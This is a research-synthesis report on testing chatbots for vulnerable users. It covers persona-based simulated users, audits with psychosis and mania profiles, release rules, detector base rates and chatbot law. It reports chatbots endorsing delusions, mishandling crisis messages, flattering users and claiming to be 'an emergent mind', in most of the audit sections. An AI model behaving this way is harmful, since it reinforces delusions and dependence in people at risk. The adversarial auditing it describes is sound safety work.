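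Every extra comparison is expensive, so most teams should choose one or two groups, defined by situation or trait, and recruit enough people in each to analyse the groups separately. A group could be daily users who have few people to confide in, for a companion app, or people who take several medicines, for a chatbot that answers questions about them. The team should still record everyone's age and gender to check who is missing from the sample.

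## Simulating users who differ

Recruiting enough people from even one small group is slow and expensive, and some people are too unwell to take part. Simulated users are cheap and can't be harmed, so they are a good way to test how a chatbot behaves towards a certain kind of user. They are much weaker evidence of how a real person of that kind would react, because a language model's responses can fit a theory about lonely people without being like those of anyone who is actually lonely.

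### How to run a simulation

Suppose a team wants to know whether its companion app responds differently to people with nobody to confide in, or whether those people see more of a mind in it. The team first writes a persona, a short description used as instructions for a language model playing the user. The persona could say, "You moved to a new city in March and haven't told anyone there about your divorce." If it said, "You are lonely and think of the app as a friend," the team would only learn that the model follows instructions. The team also needs a neutral persona of about the same length and, if possible, an opposite one, such as a user with several close friends nearby.

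The next step is to write the scenarios, which are the user's reasons for opening the app. For example, the user might want help with a birthday message for her brother. Every persona should get the same scenarios, and none of the scenarios should contradict a persona, or the model playing the user will have to ignore some of its instructions.

The team then runs each combination of persona and scenario over many turns, and repeats each conversation several times because both models' replies vary. If the app discourages a user from seeing her friends in 5 per cent of conversations, three runs have only a 14 per cent chance of revealing this (1 − 0.95^3), and the team would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance. The simulated user also needs a way to end the conversation, since real people get bored or annoyed and leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes a popular test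 of customer-service agents because its simulated customers can't decide that they no longer want what they came for.

A judge, usually another language model, scores the conversations, and people score a sample of them to check the judge. The judge needs the persona to score whether a reply is safe for that user, as in context-aware judging. But when it scores whether the user treats the app as having a mind, seeing the persona could lead it to mistake ordinary remarks for evidence that the user does.

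Finally, the team compares each persona with the neutral one in the same scenarios. If 30 per cent of the lonely user's messages treat the app as having a mind, and 20 per cent of the neutral user's do, the persona's effect is 10 percentage points.

### Thirteen kinds of user

Yan and colleagues followed a procedure like this in autumn 2026. They took 13 user characteristics from earlier research, including the "Big Five" personality traits, attachment anxiety, an unmet need for company and low knowledge of AI. They wrote a persona of two or three sentences for each. The persona for unmet need for company begins "You feel a persistent lack of meaningful connection" and adds that the user misses being listened to. They also gave every simulated user five mundane facts about their life, such as their working hours.

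The simulated users brought 100 scenarios to an assistant, half of them ordinary tasks and half requests for personal guidance. Conversations lasted at most ten exchanges. The assistant was neutral, sycophantic or "prosocial" (encouraging users to rely on themselves and the people around them). In half of the conditions it had the five facts. The researchers generated 23,400 conversations, used 1,560 of them to develop their measure and analysed the other 21,840.

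The researchers coded each message for mind attribution. A message counted if the user treated the assistant as having a mental state or capacity. For example, "I haven't told anyone this" counted because it addresses the assistant as a listener. "What do you think?" also counted, but thanks alone did not. A language model labelled the messages in the 1,560 conversations, given only each message and the one before it. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on those labels to code the rest.

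Two trained people coded the same 30 user messages. Their agreement was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.80 with the language model as a third coder. Those are good scores, but the sample is small, and only six or seven of the messages attributed a mind to the assistant.

On average, simulated users attributed a mind to the assistant in about 34 per cent of their messages. Nine of the 13 characteristics raised this share. Attachment anxiety raised it most, by 13.4 percentage points, and an unmet need for company raised it by 10.2 points. Two neutral paragraphs, one of which described the user's height, hair and favourite colour, changed it by less than a point, so a longer persona alone doesn't explain the effects.

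Requests for an opinion account for part of the largest effects. When the researchers excluded messages with phrases like "What do you think?", the effect of attachment anxiety fell to 6.5 points, and the effect of an unmet need for company shrank by 16 per cent.

### The model that plays the user

Results differed widely between the four models that played the user, which the averages don't show. OSim-8B was trained to simulate human behaviour, while the other three are general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows how many percentage points some of the characteristics added to the share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant.

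| Characteristic | Average | OSim-8B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6-luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | 13.4 | 18.2 | 24.0 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Extraversion | 12.1 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Unmet need for company | 10.2 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Openness | 8.5 | 22.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Need to understand and predict | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Low knowledge of AI | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

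Two teams could use the same persona, word for word, and reach different conclusions because they used different models. A team that used only Claude Haiku 5.5 would conclude that anxiously attached users are the ones to worry about. A team that used only GPT-6.1 Sol would find that attachment anxiety hardly matters and that the need to understand and predict things matters most.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for attachment anxiety, 8.0 to 18.7 points, describes only the average effect across the pairs of models in the study. Yan and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval for the effect in a new pair of models, and it includes zero. A team that switches to a new simulator could therefore find no effect.

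Some of the variation comes from how much the models write. OSim-8B's median message was 183 words and GPT-6-luna's was 56, and a longer message has more room for a remark that counts. When the researchers compared messages of similar length, the effect of extraversion fell by about half, but 87 per cent of the effect of attachment anxiety remained.

OSim-8B attributed more mind to the assistant when its persona lacked company, but it also did so with the opposite persona, which had plenty of people to talk to (an increase of 11.2 points). The second increase almost vanished when the researchers excluded messages that reused words from the persona. OSim-8B had apparently been repeating its instructions, and the repetition was counted as mind attribution. This error would have gone unnoticed without the opposite persona. Across all the models, simulated users who lacked company scored 6.9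 points higher than those who had it, which is probably a fairer estimate of the effect than 10.2 points.

### Simulating people or simulating a theory

The simulated users fit the three-factor theory better than real people do. Simulated users who lacked company clearly saw more of a mind in the assistant, as the theory predicts, but the registered replication found little or no link between loneliness and anthropomorphism in real people.

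The two results could both be right. The replication was about gadgets, not chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users who wanted company saw more of a mind in it, although lonely users did not. The persona for unmet need combines a lasting lack of connection, which is close to loneliness, with a wish for someone to listen, so the simulation can't show which of the two produced the effect.

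But the simulation would probably have found the effect even if it didn't exist in people. Language models have almost certainly learned from texts that explain the theory, and from many stories in which a lonely person befriends a machine. A model given a lonely persona can produce what people would expect such a character to say. Yan and colleagues take the agreement with earlier research as some support for their simulated users, while stressing that only a study with people can confirm the results. The support is weak, because results from a simulator that had only learned the theory would also match the earlier research.

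The coding scheme adds to the circularity. The persona for unmet need describes a user who misses being listened to, and the scheme counts messages that treat the assistant as a listener as mind attribution. The persona for attachment anxiety includes an instruction to seek reassurance, which the user can easily do by asking what the assistant thinks.

A team can test a simulator better by checking whether it reproduces a human result that the theory gets wrong or that few people would guess. The team could write one persona who has been lonely for years but doesn't feel like talking, and another who has plenty of friends but wants company tonight. If the simulated users show the reverse of what the Replika trial found, the simulator is probably drawing on a stereotype. The team should use unpublished human data if it can, because the model's training data may include the published result.

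### Simulated and real users compared

Several 2026 studies have compared simulated users directly with people. The most thorough is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same airline or shop customers, using the same AI agent for 165 tasks such as booking a flight.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. About 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent. The models also gave more details at once and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

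Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into a score out of 100 for how closely a simulator resembled people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Telling one model how real customers behave made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

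Language models also judged the conversations differently from the people who took part. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did, by 55 per cent of the scale's length. An evaluator who asks a model how human a chatbot seems could therefore get a very inflated rating.

Even the people in this study were acting, since they were told what to buy or cancel. They may have been less patient than someone who really needs the flight, or less upset when it fell through. The researchers also warn that the results may not extend to clinical or social conversations. Nobody has made a comparison on this scale with people in distress.

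*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that models trained specifically to play users generally sound much more natural than ordinary chatbots told to do so, but cover less of what they are supposed to bring up. Real conversations still had a 28.2 per cent lead in naturalness over the best simulator. In a persona test, a model that sounds natural may therefore leave out important details, such as that the persona takes five medicines, while one that sticks to its character may sound artificial.

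Simulated users may also differ from one another less than real people do, or in the wrong ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which simulations hid differences in how well a system served demographic groups. A team therefore can't assume that a set of personas will reveal whether its product works worse for some people.

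Using a model to check realism also has limits. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a language model scored how faithfully pairs of simulated users imitated a real one, and the researchers independently chose the better imitation in each pair. They agreed with the model in 97.4 per cent of cases when its scores differed by at least three points, but in 80.5 per cent when they differed by one. Small score differences between simulators are therefore weak evidence without a human check.

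### An audit with 30 vulnerable profiles

Audits that use vulnerable personas mainly measure what the chatbot does, so they depend less on whether the simulated user reacts as a person would. The largest one here is reported in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, Nature Medicine, August 2026). It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, approval for a risky plan or closeness to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

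Another Claude model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as conversations went on, and were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A psychologically healthy simulated user who wanted the same six things got significantly safer responses, so the vulnerability itself affected how the chatbot responded.

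Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models were also the auditors, playing the user and judging the results, so Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as the auditor. Its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that the choice of auditor doesn't explain its lead, but they compare this score with the 3.02 that GPT-5 got from the Claude auditor. The other chatbots might also have scored higher with GPT-5 as the auditor. The lead would then be real, but this comparison can't show how big it is.

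The check on the judge is only partly reassuring. Twenty-seven doctors rated individual exchanges, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's. This is slightly higher than the correlation between two doctors (0.41), but that mostly shows how much doctors disagree about a single reply. The doctors also found 80 per cent of the simulated messages plausible or genuine, but a message that one person could plausibly send may not be typical of people with psychosis.

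These scores are not rates of harm, because the researchers told the simulated users to try to draw out unsafe responses, which most patients don't do. The audit is better at showing where a chatbot is weak and how it might improve. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies stayed safer for at least five turns.

### A long history of delusional conversation

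Ten turns is much shorter than the conversations in the case reports. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) therefore gave five models a 116-turn conversation history to continue. A researcher had created the history by chatting with an earlier version of ChatGPT while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot has taken the name Anima and claims to be conscious.

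The researchers then sent each model test messages in which Lee proposes, for example, to stop his medication or cut off his family. They sent these with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. People who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risk, such as endorsing a delusion, and for safety, such as suggesting that Lee seek help.

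| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full conversation. When Lee asked about its consciousness, GPT-4o denied having any with no history but called itself "an emergent mind" after 116 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew. A test with no history would have underestimated both GPT-4o's danger and the safer models' ability to recognize that something was wrong.

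This design gives every model the same input, but it also makes each one continue a conversation it might never have had. GPT-5.2 Instant might have challenged Lee by turn 20, or might have gone along with him more subtly. The study therefore shows how well a model recovers from a bad conversation but not how likely it is to get into one. The results also come from a single fictional user, with only one reply per model for each message and length of history, apart from a few repeats.

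*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the study for testing only five models, using a script that wasn't tightly controlled, and leaving out delusions about AI. The last criticism seems only partly fair, since Anima's supposed consciousness is central to the later conversation.

### Single messages, and newer models

In a study that JAMA Psychiatry published in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested how three versions of ChatGPT responded to single messages. They wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make and compared ChatGPT's responses with its responses to 79 ordinary statements, according to The Washington Times (2026). JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions often responded inappropriately or only partly appropriately, and that GPT-5 did better than the free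 version.

The ratio in PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* can be large simply because a chatbot rarely responds badly to ordinary statements, so it doesn't show how often the free version fails. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that testing single messages may underestimate the problem, because models tend to get worse in long conversations. The Nicholls study suggests that this is true of some models but not others.

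Tests that use single messages can also miss a risk that the user doesn't state. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used scripted 12-turn conversations, and every model did badly when a user gradually planned a cult but called it a commune or retreat.

| Study | User | Length | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Language model with one of 30 profiles | Up to 10 turns | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, Llama 3.1 |
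| Nicholls and colleagues | Researcher playing one man | One reply after 0, 50 or 116 turns | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Shen and colleagues | Written statements | One message | Three versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-5 |

All the named models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated users, but those scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own policies and can't be compared with the scores in the older audits. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* tested GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it used only one message per conversation and didn't cover psychosis. The older audits' scores are therefore a poor guide to current products, although their methods still work.

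A team that repeats one of these audits should test the finished app. Weilnhammer's and Nicholls's groups both tested the models through an API, the connection software developers use, which leaves out the app's own instructions, memory and safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API responses with those in ordinary chat apps for this reason, and notes that testers almost never use the apps.

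### What a simulation can establish

If a chatbot tells a simulated patient to stop taking his antipsychotic, the failure is real as long as a person could plausibly have written the messages that led to it. The team can fix the chatbot and replay the same messages to see whether the new version does better, without knowing how common such patients are or whether the simulation was realistic in other ways.

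Passing a test with simulated users is weaker evidence than failing one, because a simulated user who explains everything clearly and never gets angry is easier for the chatbot to handle than many real users. Testing with several simulators and replaying messages from donated chat logs both help, but neither shows that the chatbot is safe with people who write differently from the simulators and the donors.

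Simulation can't show whether a real patient would have followed the advice or come back the next night. In the Yan study, a sycophantic assistant presented itself as having a mind much more often (an increase of 15.2 points), yet simulated users attributed hardly any more mind to it (1.0 point). The researchers warn against taking this as proof that flattery is harmless, and cite a study by Cohen and colleagues in which an AI's characteristics mattered much more to people than to simulated users. Mind attribution in the simulation usually peaked by the second exchange, whereas real users can become attached over weeks.

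Simulations are still useful for deciding what to study in people. Attachment anxiety had the largest average effect, but consistency across simulators matters more for a team that can afford to study only one or two groups. An unmet need for company and a need to understand and predict things each raised mind attribution by at least 5 points with all four simulators. Both also have some support from human data, in the Replika trial and the loneliness replication, so they are good candidates for a study of real users.

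## Deciding on release, safeguards and monitoring

The chatbot version that is safest for most users may not be the safest for a small vulnerable group, so a team needs a rule for deciding which version to release when results differ between groups. The team should choose the rule before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever rule favours the version it already wanted to release.

### Three rules that pick three versions

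Suppose a company has three versions of a companion app and 100,000 users, 5,000 of whom have nobody to confide in. Version A is warm and will discuss anything, and Version B is more reserved. Version C refuses to discuss health, which protects some isolated users but leaves many others without advice they need. The table shows how many people would be seriously harmed in a year if everyone used the same version.

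| Version | Isolated users (5,000) | Other users (95,000) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 (8%) | 475 (0.5%) | 875 (0.88%) |
| B | 200 (4%) | 855 (0.9%) | 1,055 (1.06%) |
| C | 150 (3%) | 1,900 (2%) | 2,050 (2.05%) |

If the company judges by the average, it will choose A, even though 8 per cent of isolated users would be harmed. If it judges by the worst-off group, it will choose C, because no group's rate of harm under C is above 3 per cent. But compared with B, C spares 50 isolated users and harms 1,045 other people. The company could also set a limit for each group. With limits of 5 per cent for isolated users and 1 per cent for everyone else, only B passes.

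Setting a limit on harm for each group is usually the best of these rules. It stops a company from accepting a lot of harm to a few people for a slight gain to everyone else, or from letting a tiny gain for one group justify any amount of harm to the others. If several versions meet the limits, the company can choose the one with the lowest average harm.

Setting the limits is the hard part. A rate of five per cent might be tolerable for a few weeks of poor sleep, but not for suicide attempts. The team also needs to know how similar people fare without the product, since some isolated people would come to harm anyway.

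Small samples make limits hard to apply. If a test includes 200 isolated users and eight come to harm, the estimate is 4 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from 2 to 8 per cent. If the observed rate is 4 per cent, the team would need about 1,500 isolated users to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent. Even if nobody comes to harm in a group of 60, the true rate could be almost 5 per cent. The worst-off rule is even more sensitive to chance, because one case in a group of ten gives that group a rate of 10 per cent.

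### One cautious default or several versions

If the company could identify isolated users perfectly, it could give them C and everyone else A. 625 people would then be harmed, fewer than with any single version. Even a detector that finds 90 per cent of isolated users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would keep the total to about 664.

A cautious default needs no detector, so it also protects people whom a detector would miss. It is the better choice when it takes very little away from other users. For example, hardly anyone loses out if a chatbot never encourages people to stop taking an antipsychotic. Adapted safeguards make more sense when a cautious default would take away something many people value, such as a romantic character or a long conversation.

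The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, which compared five versions of a model from cold to very friendly, gives some support for giving all users the same default version. Whichever version they used, people who already used AI heavily scored about 11 points higher out of 100 than people who rarely or never used it, for relying on the chatbot and for feeling sad when conversations ended. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular groups responded more strongly to a companion-like chatbot, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They could have missed modest differences, but they identified no group for whom a company could reserve the colder version.

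### Detecting a rare condition

Adapted safeguards run into the same difficulty as screening questionnaires when the condition is rare. Take the 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector has 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of users in this state, and 99 per cent specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users:

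- 70 are in this state, and the detector flags 63 of them.
- 99,930 are not, and the detector flags about 999 of them.
- The share of flags that are correct is 63 / (63 + 999), or about 6 per cent.

The detector is reasonably accurate. If it looked for a condition that affects 5 per cent of users, 83 per cent of its flags would be correct. For even half of its flags for the rare condition to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 6 in every 10,000 healthy users.

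Repeated checks also add to the number of people falsely flagged. If the detector checks everyone once a week and its errors are independent, it will falsely flag about 41 per cent of healthy users at least once within a year (1 − 0.99^52). Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists who write about madness, so the detector would falsely flag fewer people but flag them many times.

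With about 16 false flags for each correct one, a response to a flag is worthwhile only if it helps a person who is ill more than 16 times as much as it harms a person who isn't. Asking how the user has been sleeping easily meets that standard, as does replying more carefully, but locking the account or calling a relative may not. A sensible system therefore starts with a mild response and has a trained person check the conversation before it does anything drastic.

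### What the common safeguards achieve

An age check helps minors only if the protected version it sends them to is safer. Suppose 5 per cent of a million users are under 18, and a check classifies 90 per cent of minors and 90 per cent of adults correctly. The protected version would then go to 45,000 minors and 95,000 adults, while 5,000 minors would get the adult version. The large randomized trials of chatbot use tested adults, so they can't show whether a protected version makes teenagers safer. An age check also doesn't protect vulnerable adults, who need safeguards of their own.

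Reminders that the user is talking to an AI have the weakest rationale, at least for people who chose a companion app. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and become more attached.

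Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that a reminder could make an isolated person feel even more alone. In the most extreme case, they fear it could prompt suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message. They didn't test reminders, and one message can't show how often this happens. Still, the warning is a good reason to test the timing of reminders with isolated users, and perhaps to pause reminders when a user is in distress. A reminder is more clearly useful to someone who could mistake the chatbot for a person, such as a customer who thinks she is messaging a human adviser.

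Better evidence supports making the chatbot less human-like, but the effect isn't simple. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, by 6 points out of 100. They did not find the warmer versions more helpful, which suggests that a company can make a chatbot colder without making it less useful.

The researchers also looked for people who wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 20 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or about 5,000 more per 100,000 users. The researchers measured wanting by how sad participants felt when conversations ended. That sadness rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the pattern isn't the same as addiction.

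Attachment peaked at moderate warmth. A company that replaces a very warm character with a moderately warm one could therefore make users more attached. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

Changing the manner of a chatbot that people already love is riskier than launching a reserved one. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion during a lonely and stressful period. When an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing it wasn't human. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, describes severely attached users who cried when the AI used clinical language. These accounts don't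 show how common the reaction is, but a company can reduce the risk by giving new users the more reserved version first and warning existing users before it changes theirs.

Limits on long sessions would help most if long sessions caused the harm, but in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, heavy use was only correlated with harm. Limits could still plausibly help someone who has been talking to a chatbot all night, and Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend break prompts and nudges to go to sleep.

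Some effects also appear with little use. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly chose about half of a large sample of French adults and asked them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. Osmonbekov (2026) adds in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The sessions in Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted only five to ten minutes. A three-hour limit would have affected hardly anyone who followed the instructions in either study.

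Chatbots have often handled crises badly, even though referral to human help is the obvious response. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a test in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. A correct referral helps only if it leads to contact, and clinicians in the Sona trial reached fewer than half of the people whose answers raised concern. A team should therefore record how many people speak to someone, not how many see a helpline number.

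### Privacy, stigma and the case for leaving people alone

To adapt safeguards to vulnerable users, a company has to know or guess who they are, and the same information could be used to exploit them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalization, acknowledges that a model with this information could tailor its persuasion to each person's weak points. A company that knows which users are lonely could offer them a helpline, but it could also try to sell them a more expensive subscription. Keeping safety data away from the sales and marketing teams reduces the temptation to exploit it, and deleting the data quickly reduces the damage from a leak.

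A label such as "possible psychosis" could embarrass a user or cost her a job if it became known, and about 94 per cent of the labels in the screening example would be wrong. People who fear being labelled may also stop telling the chatbot how they feel, and then it can't help them. Responding to what the user has just written is less intrusive than storing a judgment about what kind of person she is. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend telling users when and why a safeguard is active, which would let them object to a mistake.

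The objection about paternalism is strongest when a safeguard takes away something that helps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that warm chatbots help. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to a person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had only a small effect. In a further study, people talked to the human-like chatbot every day for a week, with similar results. Osmonbekov also reports that loneliness fell in a New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults.

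These results conflict with those of the French experiment, but the difference in timing could explain much of the conflict. Pleasant conversations may relieve loneliness for an evening but, over a month, replace some time with friends. Kirk and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and by the end there was no discernible effect on loneliness or wellbeing.

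A chatbot's average effect on the public doesn't determine what is best for a housebound widow with no friends for it to displace. An hour of comfort each evening could be worth having even if it never cures her loneliness. Adults in her position should generally be able to choose a warm chatbot, with protection against specific dangers such as bad medical advice or pressure to spend money. The case for restricting children's access is stronger but also has limits. California's governor vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025, objecting that it could in effect ban young people from using the technology, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064*.

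### What the law requires in December 2026

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the company didn't intend this, because the article covers a system's effects as well as its objective.

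It is less clear which chatbot users this ban protects. The Act's recitals give living in extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a vulnerable situation, but they don't mention loneliness. Their definition of disability covers long-term mental impairments, so it would probably include someone who has had schizophrenia for years but might not include someone in their first week of mania.

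Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This test assumes a typical user, though the recitals say that providers should take account of age and disability when the system is meant for such groups. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk category. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, a 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not this one.

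EU consumer law addresses the typical user more explicitly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) normally judges a sales practice by its effect on the average consumer. But a practice may be likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably foresee this, Article 5(3) judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. A company whose own tests show that confused older users buy whatever a chatbot recommends would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

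In the United States, several states have passed laws on companion chatbots, most of them aimed at protecting minors.

| Law | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 budget law | Now | A protocol for suicidal users, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human at least once a day and in chats of more than three hours |
| California SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | A protocol for suicidal users, and for minors, AI disclosure, break reminders and no sexually explicit material |
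| New York S. 9051-B | From 1 January 2027 | A ban on 12 kinds of unsafe feature for minors, with age checks |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | From 1 January 2027 | New rules for chatbots that interact with minors |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Child-safety risk assessments, independent audits and a right to sue |

The New York State Senate describes the 2025 law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes SB 243, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* gives the dates for Oregon and Washington. Washington's law also restricts manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, these include mimicking a romantic partner and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

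New York's new law goes furthest in regulating human-likeness. The State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars chatbots from suggesting to minors that they are alive or feel human emotions, from flattering them, and from encouraging them to keep the conversations secret. It defines deception by its effect on minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", which is almost the opposite of the EU's circumspect reader. Companies must check a user's age before offering any of the 12 restricted features, so anyone who hasn't passed a check gets a chatbot without them. Companies can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult, and must delete the data from the check immediately.

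One of the 12 bans could interfere with safeguards. It prohibits using information about a minor's mental or physical health that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The obvious aim is to stop companion chatbots from exploiting this information. But read literally, the ban could also stop a company from noticing that a teenager has sounded more hopeless every night for a week. Companies will need the attorney general, who can issue rules under the law, to clarify whether the ban applies to this kind of safety monitoring.

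California's SB 1119 matters most to people who design evaluations. According to CalMatters's summary (2026), companies will have to assess risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and document the results of any evaluation of the harms the law covers. Auditors must certify their results under penalty of perjury. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law will also set time limits for minors and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

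These state laws do much less for vulnerable adults. The protocols in New York and California wouldn't help a 40-year-old in a manic episode who never mentions suicide. A company that does only what the law requires could therefore miss the kind of case psychiatrists have described.

### What to monitor after release

Complaint counts miss people who don't think anything is wrong. The London patient trusted his chatbot more than his doctors, so he would have had no reason to complain. Suppose Version B harms 200 isolated users and 2 per cent complain, while a price rise annoys 20,000 people and 10 per cent complain. The company would receive four complaints about harm and 2,000 about the price.

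Public reviews have similar gaps. Rauh and colleagues searched app store reviews for signs of manipulation, but excluded reviews that weren't in English or were shorter than six tokens (words or parts of words). This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it also removes reviews from people who write in other languages or can only manage a short message such as "please help me".

Satisfaction scores can be misleading. Osmonbekov reports that the French participants enjoyed the conversations that left them lonelier. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warm versions as 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A company that asked for ratings only on the first day would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth. People with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging than others,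 yet wanted more AI companionship in future.

The best check is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few months and compare their wellbeing with that of users on the new version. The follow-up survey should cover sleep, loneliness and time spent with other people. It should include people who have stopped using the product and oversample the groups that the team chose before release.

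Usage logs can provide earlier warnings, such as more conversations at three in the morning or repeated requests for the same reassurance. These signs justify a closer look but don't establish harm, since a nurse who works nights may also chat at that hour. Families and clinicians also need a way to report problems, because they may notice a change before the user does. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend reporting adverse events and updating the product in response.

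Reviewers should read some conversations that the detector didn't flag, but this won't reveal much about rare conditions. In the screening example, the detector misses seven people among almost 99,000 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to check about 14,000 users to find one. They can find out what the detector misses with far less work by running it on known cases, such as donated chat logs from people who have recovered.

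The team should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the new version. It could reasonably use the limits it set for each group before release, with a lower threshold for pausing the rollout while it investigates.

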